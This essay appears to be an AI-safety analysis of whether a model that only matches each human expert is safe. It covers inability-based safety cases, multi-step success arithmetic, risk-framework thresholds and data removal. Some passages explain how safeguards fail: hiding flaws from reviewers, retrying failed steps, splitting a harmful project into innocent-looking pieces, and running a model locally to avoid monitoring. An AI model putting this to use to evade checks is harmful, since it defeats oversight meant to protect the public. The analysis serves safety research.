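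Deliberate deception is a harder case because hiding a flaw from an expert is itself a task, and some people, such as successful forgers, are very good at it. A model can match the best of them without exceeding the per-task bound. So although the bound guarantees that an expert could have written the flawed work, another expert might not find the flaw.

A model can also produce more work than experts have time to check. If it drafts a contract in ten seconds and a lawyer needs an hour to review it, one copy of the model can keep 360 lawyers busy. An employer who can't afford that many will review only a sample or ask each lawyer to read faster, and the third premise will no longer be true.

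### The argument from inability

Developers sometimes defend a system with a *safety case*, a structured argument that it is safe enough for a particular use. One kind of safety case says that the model couldn't cause serious harm even if it tried:

1. To cause a certain harm, the model would have to complete several tasks.
2. Tests show that the model can't do those tasks well enough.
3. The tests bring out everything that the model can do.

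This argument is sound if the model fails almost completely at even one task that no plan can avoid. The probability of completing a whole project can't be higher than the probability of completing its hardest necessary step:

$$P(\text{all steps succeed}) \le \min_t P(\text{step } t \text{ succeeds})$$

If the model succeeds at one essential step only once in a thousand attempts, it succeeds at the project at most once in a thousand attempts, however good it is at everything else. This version of the argument does not assume any human ceiling.

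The argument fails when "not well enough" means "not as well as an expert". Suppose a harmful project has four steps in four fields, and an expert succeeds 90% of the time in their own field and 5% of the time in the others. A developer tests the model and finds that it succeeds 85% of the time on each step, which is below expert level. If the steps are independent, the model completes the project 52% of the time, while an expert working alone completes it about once in 9,000 attempts.

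Results below expert level would support a weaker conclusion under the profile form. If one person matched or beat the model on every step, the model would do no better than that person on the whole project. The developer could then say the model was no more dangerous than that kind of person, who might still be dangerous.

A developer who wants to rule out the combination has to set much lower limits for each step. To keep four independent steps below a combined success rate of 1 in 1,000, with the same limit $c$ for each, the limit has to satisfy

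$$c^4 \le 0.001, \quad \text{so} \quad c \le 0.18$$

An 18% limit is far below the expert's 90%, but it assumes a single attempt at each step. If the model can tell when a step has failed and try it up to ten times, its chance of completing each step rises from 18% to about 86%, and its chance of completing the project rises to about 54%. Retries are often possible in writing code, but much less so in laboratory work when a failed step causes an explosion.

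A model's inability to do one essential step also gives no protection if its user can do that step. A broad model is especially useful to a specialist with bad intentions, because it supplies the skills the specialist lacks. Conjecture's proposal has the same gap. Conjecture says that emulations would not solve misuse, and later describes a successful emulation as moving the main risk from misalignment, where the system itself pursues the wrong goals, to misuse by people.

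The third premise is hard to establish for any model. As Conjecture points out, people discovered many of GPT-3's abilities long after its release. A model can also do badly on a step in isolation but better in a project where earlier steps supply useful information. Similarly, the models in *ImplicitHop* could combine facts in the prompt that they failed to combine from memory. Testing whole projects would address both this problem and the multiplication of skills, but a developer can't safely run the harmful project and has to find a harmless one that requires the same combination of skills.

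The table compares these arguments with Cohen and Hutter's argument from humanity's track record.

| Argument | What it claims | Bound it needs | What remains if only the per-task bound holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track record | No human has gained total control, so a good imitator of humans won't either | Profile form | Human motives still protect people if a project's purpose is visible in at least one step |
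| Familiarity | Institutions that contain people will contain the system | Profile form, with human speed, few copies and human-like motives | Rules for work in a single field may still fit, but protections that rely on people lacking a second skill fail |
| Expert checking | An expert can review every output before anyone acts on it | Per-task bound, with experts who notice flaws and have time to look | Most of the argument for work in one field, and much less for work that depends on several |
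| Inability, from results below expert level | The model does worse than experts at each step, so it can't complete the harmful project | Profile form, which shows only that it does no better than some person | Very little, since the model may do nearly as well as a team of experts |
| Inability, from failure at an essential step | The model almost always fails at a step that no plan can avoid | None | All of it, unless the model can retry or somebody else can do the step |

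## What follows when only the per-task bound holds

Suppose a model matches the lawyer at law, the chemist at chemistry and the programmer at code, with scores of 90, 85 and 95. It beats nobody at their own work, so the per-task bound only just holds. It would complete the earlier project, which needs a patent, a synthesis and software, about 73% of the time, compared with about 6% for the best of the three people working alone.

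### Rare combinations of skills

Some projects never happen because hardly anyone has all the necessary skills and also wants to do the work. Suppose a project needs three unrelated skills, and 1 person in 1,000 has each of them. Suppose also that 1 person in a million wants to do it, whatever their skills. In a world of 8 billion people, the expected numbers are:

| Group | Expected number of people |
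|---|---|
| Have all three skills | 8 |
| Want to do the project | 8,000 |
| Want to do it and have one particular skill | 8 |
| Want to do it and have all three skills | 0.000008 |
| Want to do it and could use a model with all three skills | Up to 8,000 |

The model could raise the number of people both willing and able to do the project alone from almost certainly zero to thousands. The real increase would be smaller, because related skills often go together and people can study or recruit others. But if fields keep getting deeper, as Jones's argument about specialization suggests, more projects will be of this kind.

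For useful projects, this is a large benefit. The history of the CT scanner shows how long an answer in one field can go unnoticed in another. In 1956 the physicist Allan Cormack was working part-time at a hospital in Cape Town, where doctors planned radiation treatment as if the body absorbed radiation evenly. To plan it better, they needed to know the absorption $f$ at each point inside the patient. An X-ray beam gives only the total along its path $L$:

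$$p(L) = \int_L f\, ds$$

Cormack had to work out $f$ from measurements along many lines. He published a solution in 1963 and 1964, and almost nobody responded. As he recalled in his 1979 Nobel lecture, he later learned that the mathematician Johann Radon had solved the problem in 1917. The engineer Godfrey Hounsfield, who independently developed the first clinical scanner, shared the Nobel Prize with him.

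A model competent in both radiology and mathematics might have saved Cormack years of work. He already had a precise question, so the model would only have had to match it to Radon's. That is easier than noticing, as Swanson did, that research on fish oil was relevant to Raynaud's syndrome. But knowing both fields wouldn't have produced a scanner in 1917, because nobody had the computers to do the calculations.

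### Missing expertise in companies' risk frameworks

The same breadth could help someone who wants to cause serious harm. AI companies treat lack of expertise as one barrier to such harm, and some of their safety thresholds depend on whether a model would remove that barrier.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company doesn't deploy a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says a model reaches this threshold in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help to create known threats, compared with what they could do using the tools available in 2021. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background.

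Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, also covers new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic (2026) revised the threshold for these in May. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that the earlier version focused on help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. A model now reaches the threshold if it could substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of such a weapon.

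A model can reach the threshold for helping a novice, or the one for replacing world-leading specialists, without exceeding the per-task bound. Helping a novice requires only knowledge that specialists already have, and replacing the specialists requires only matching them. Evidence that a model is "no better than the best human" at each relevant task therefore doesn't show that it is below either threshold.

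Anthropic's revised wording fits the problem of breadth better than the old wording. If a team already has expert backing, a model adds little by supplying the same expertise. The new threshold covers the whole project, so a model could reach it by combining familiar skills.

OpenAI's definition of a novice seems broad enough to include someone who is an expert in one relevant field but not in the others. A trial that recruited only beginners would underestimate how much the model could help such a person.

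Companies mostly respond to these thresholds by controlling access to a model's abilities. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic commits to at least its "ASL-3" protections at the biological and chemical thresholds, whatever its competitors do. These protections include classifiers that screen for dangerous content, restrictions on who can use the model, and security measures, none of which narrows the model's range of abilities.

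*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising its framework after its Astra model came close to a critical threshold for cyberattacks.

### Is the model just a well-staffed organisation?

The obvious objection is that a model that only equals each specialist at their own task is like a well-staffed organisation. People already combine specialists by forming teams. A pharmaceutical company employs lawyers, chemists and programmers, and a government employs experts in nearly everything. Societies have laws for dealing with such organisations and mostly tolerate them.

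The mathematics partly supports this. If a project needs every part to succeed, the parts are independent and the model stays within the per-task bound on each, then

$$\prod_t m(t) \le \prod_t \max_i s_i(t)$$

The right-hand side is the success rate of an ideal team that has the best person on each part and loses nothing when the members combine their work. For the lawyer, the chemist and the programmer, it is 73%, the same as the model's. So the model can't do better than this team, no matter how much it outperforms any one member.

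The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a related distinction in *Superintelligence* (2014). A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any existing cognitive system across many general domains. A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Collective intelligence works best on problems that people can divide into parts, solve in parallel and check separately.

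The model resembles Bostrom's collective type, since its advantage comes from combining ordinary expert skills. It needn't be a superintelligence of either type, because large organisations already have the same breadth of skills. Unlike an organisation, though, it combines them within one system, and Bostrom suggests that a collective could become a single unified intellect if its parts became integrated enough. The inequality above applies only to work that divides into parts, so it gives no limit for a problem whose solution depends on noticing a connection between two fields, as Swanson did.

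Even for work that does divide into parts, real teams fall short of the ideal one, for several reasons.

**Coordination.** If every member of a team spends an hour a week talking to each of the others, this takes nine hours of each person's week in a 10-person team and all 40 hours in a 41-person team. Organisations avoid this by having managers pass on information, but a manager may not realise that a chemist's remark matters to a programmer. A model can work on both subjects in the same conversation. However, language models often fail to combine facts they know unless they write out the steps, and if several copies divide a project, they still have to send each other messages.

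**Speed.** Suppose one specialist must ask another 50 questions to complete a design, and each question depends on the last answer. If each reply takes half a working day, the questions alone take five weeks. A model that answers each question in a minute finishes in under an hour. Institutions that rely on having several weeks to notice a dangerous project would lose most of that time.

**Secrecy.** In the example of the three rare skills, about eight willing people had each skill. To form a team, they would have to find each other among 8 billion people without approaching anyone who would report them. A person with a suitable model doesn't have to recruit anyone. If a company hosts the model, it can monitor conversations, which may make the project easier to detect than a private meeting. If the user runs the model on their own computers, nobody else needs to know about the project.

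**Refusal and reporting.** People in organisations sometimes refuse to take part in a project. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter opposing the company's work on Project Maven, a US military programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google decided not to renew the contract. Suppose each of 40 people on a harmful project has an independent 5% chance of refusing or reporting it. The chance that none of them does is

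$$(1 - 0.05)^{40} \approx 0.13$$

If 40 copies of one model do the work instead, their decisions aren't independent. In the extreme case, where all the copies always make the same decision, a 5% chance of refusal leaves a 95% chance that the project goes ahead. A user can also rephrase a refused request and try again, whereas a person who refuses still knows what was asked and could tell others.

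Uniformity can also make a model safer than a team. If a developer trains it to refuse harmful projects reliably, every copy refuses, so an employer can't get around a refusal by switching to another copy, as it could by replacing a member of staff. But the model still has to recognise the project as harmful, which is difficult if the user divides it into innocent-looking pieces.

Experience of organisations is a good guide to what a broad model could achieve on work that specialists can divide among themselves. It also offers useful safeguards, such as audits and rules that require two people to approve a decision. It is a poor guide to how often people would attempt harmful projects, because organisations with that range of expertise are expensive to run and relatively rare. Their employees also have to agree to do the work, and some of them tell outsiders about it. Nobody has experience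 of a society in which millions of individuals each have the equivalent of such a staff, working quickly and without colleagues who might object.

### Training on one person's record

To restore the per-person bound, a developer could train a model on everything one person has written, said and done. The model would then have only that person's skills to imitate. Low-temperature sampling might still make it somewhat better than that person by removing random mistakes, but it wouldn't add the expertise of a second profession.

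One problem is the amount of data. Someone who wrote 2,000 words a day for 50 years would leave about 37 million words, or roughly 50 million tokens. OpenAI's public summary of GPT-6 Astra's training data lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text, at least 200,000 times as many. With current methods, the developer would probably have to train the model first on many people's writing and then on the chosen person's. The first stage would give the model the breadth that the developer was trying to avoid.

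Another problem is that people keep learning. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines *continual learning* as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence, and says that most current AI systems don't have it built in. Byrnes (2026) argues in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* that a model can't acquire this ability by imitation. A person who studies a new subject for months changes as they learn, but the imitator's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, stay fixed after training. The imitator would have to reproduce the effects of months of learning without changing its weights.

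The researcher Steven Byrnes had earlier debated this with Cole Wyeth, whose plan for safe AI relied on imitating people. Byrnes proposed a test with AlphaZero, a program that learns chess by playing against itself. A developer would stop training it at a rating of 2500, about grandmaster level, and train a second network to imitate the whole process of improvement up to that point. The test would show whether the second network, with its weights fixed, could continue the process to a rating of 3500.

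Byrnes was confident that it couldn't. Wyeth at first agreed that the claim was certainly false, but later said he hadn't realised Byrnes was including future methods. He thought a future imitator could succeed if it had the same chess simulator and played about as many games as AlphaZero would have.

Wyeth's main reply was that people learn, so a good enough imitation of a person must learn too. Training would still aim to match the person, but the resulting system would update itself as it worked, perhaps by changing its weights or through a sufficiently rich internal memory. Wyeth accepted that a developer would need to start with a very good continual learning algorithm. Byrnes agreed in principle that imitation could help find the right learning algorithm within a family that included it, but he doubted that imitation alone could produce such an algorithm.

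Byrnes also warned against simply adding another kind of learning to a finished imitator. If a model learns Pac-Man by imitating people who are kind to the ghosts, and the developer then trains it to increase its score, it will soon stop being kind. Evidence that pure imitators are safe wouldn't apply to that system. Wyeth replied that he wanted the learning itself to come from imitation, with no separate objective.

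If Byrnes is right, a model trained on one person's record would be close to a snapshot of that person, so it would stay within the per-person bound but be much less useful on long projects. If Wyeth is right, even an excellent imitation of one person could exceed what any one person can do, because it could go on learning after the person would have retired or died. If it takes ten years to master a field, a person can master four in a 40-year career. At 100 times human speed, the imitator could get through 50 years of learning in six months and master a fifth field.

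Byrnes asked why, if such an imitator were possible, Wyeth wouldn't run a million copies at 100 times human speed. Wyeth answered that it might be hard to imitate someone faithfully for 1,000 years, partly because nobody has lived that long, so there may be no right answer to imitate. This suggests limiting, for safety, both how long each copy runs and whose record it learns from.

### One author or one field at a time

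A developer could train a model on many people rather than one, then use author labels like those in Cohen's proposal about households to make it imitate one of them at a time. The developer would choose a label at the start of a project and use it in every conversation. A model given the chemist's label would then draft a lease as the chemist would, mistakes included.

The label must stay the same for the whole project, because a user who could switch from the chemist to the lawyer between conversations would get both sets of skills. The label must also make the model simulate one particular person's limits. Current models often fail to do this, and few training records show a chemist drafting a lease badly.

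A developer could fill that gap by paying specialists to attempt work outside their fields. Ten fields would give 90 pairings of a specialist with an unfamiliar field. But a model that learned to make a chemist's legal mistakes would still have the lawyer's knowledge in its weights, because it uses that knowledge under other labels. Someone with access to the weights might be able to retrain the model to ignore the label.

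Separate models for each field avoid this problem, because the chemistry model never learns law. Luo and colleagues trained a small model from scratch on neuroscience papers, and it shows that a narrow model can do well at a narrow task. An employer could also give the bookkeeper one model and the server administrator another, so that neither gained the other's skills.

The separation is easy to undo, though. A user with access to all the models can copy the output of one into another, and software can send each question to the appropriate model. Frisoni and colleagues went further and joined five of their grandmaster imitators into a single network. Somebody could also train a new model with all the separate models as its demonstrators, and skill selection would produce a broad imitator again.

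Separation therefore works only while someone controls access to the models. Even if a user combines them, an operator can inspect the messages they must exchange to work together. A single model can combine the same knowledge internally, where inspection is much harder. If the developer publishes the weights of the separate models, both the access control and the operator's ability to inspect messages disappear.

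### Leaving a field out of training

A developer could also train one broad model but leave out a dangerous field. The Chinese company Moonshot AI tried a version of this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more training after the initial stage. Moonshot planned to publish the weights, and nobody can recall a model once others have downloaded it.

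Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot noticed the model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as this further training increased. The company traced the improvement to security material in its general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both for the public version but kept ordinary programming tasks. It then compared this version with one trained with both included, using recently disclosed flaws in real software and allowing three attempts at each task.

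Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |

The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. That would matter more in a project with several such tasks. If five independent tasks all had to succeed, the chance of completing them would fall from about 61% to 35%. But the released model still kept more than four-fifths of the improvement over Kimi K3, because its hacking ability came largely from something Moonshot had left in.

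The most likely explanation is that finding a flaw in software uses much the same knowledge as writing software. The cuts also came late, when Kimi K3 could already solve a third of the tasks, and Moonshot built on it instead of starting again. Because the further training included reinforcement learning, the model could also learn skills that weren't in any human record. So the experiment is good evidence that trimming data late in training has a limited effect on a skill close to others that remain. It doesn't show what would happen if a developer removed data on a more self-contained field from the start.

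Byrnes has proposed a thought experiment about that case, in which a developer removes linear algebra, and everything that depends on it, from a model's training data. A user then gives the trained model several linear algebra textbooks. Byrnes predicts that the model couldn't answer hard questions that go beyond the textbooks. To understand an eigenvector, it first has to understand matrices and matrix multiplication, and it has only a fixed number of layers in which to do this before it writes each token. Its own notes wouldn't help, because it would have to understand those afresh each time too.

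A commenter replied that the model could write explanations suited to its own way of processing text, then build on them as it continued. The commenter thought current models were bad at this but future ones might manage it. Nobody has run the experiment. If Byrnes is right, leaving out a field with its own deep structure could give lasting protection, even against a user with a library. But such a user might be able to restore the field by supplying enough text if the commenter is right.

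In either case, leaving out one field wouldn't restore the per-person bound. A model that equals the specialists in ten fields would still be far broader than any person after losing one. To bring it back within the profile form, the developer would have to remove almost all of the fields, which would defeat most of the purpose of building it. Removing one field can still block a particular harmful project if that field is essential and the model can't do the work without it, but it won't stop a user who is already an expert in that field.
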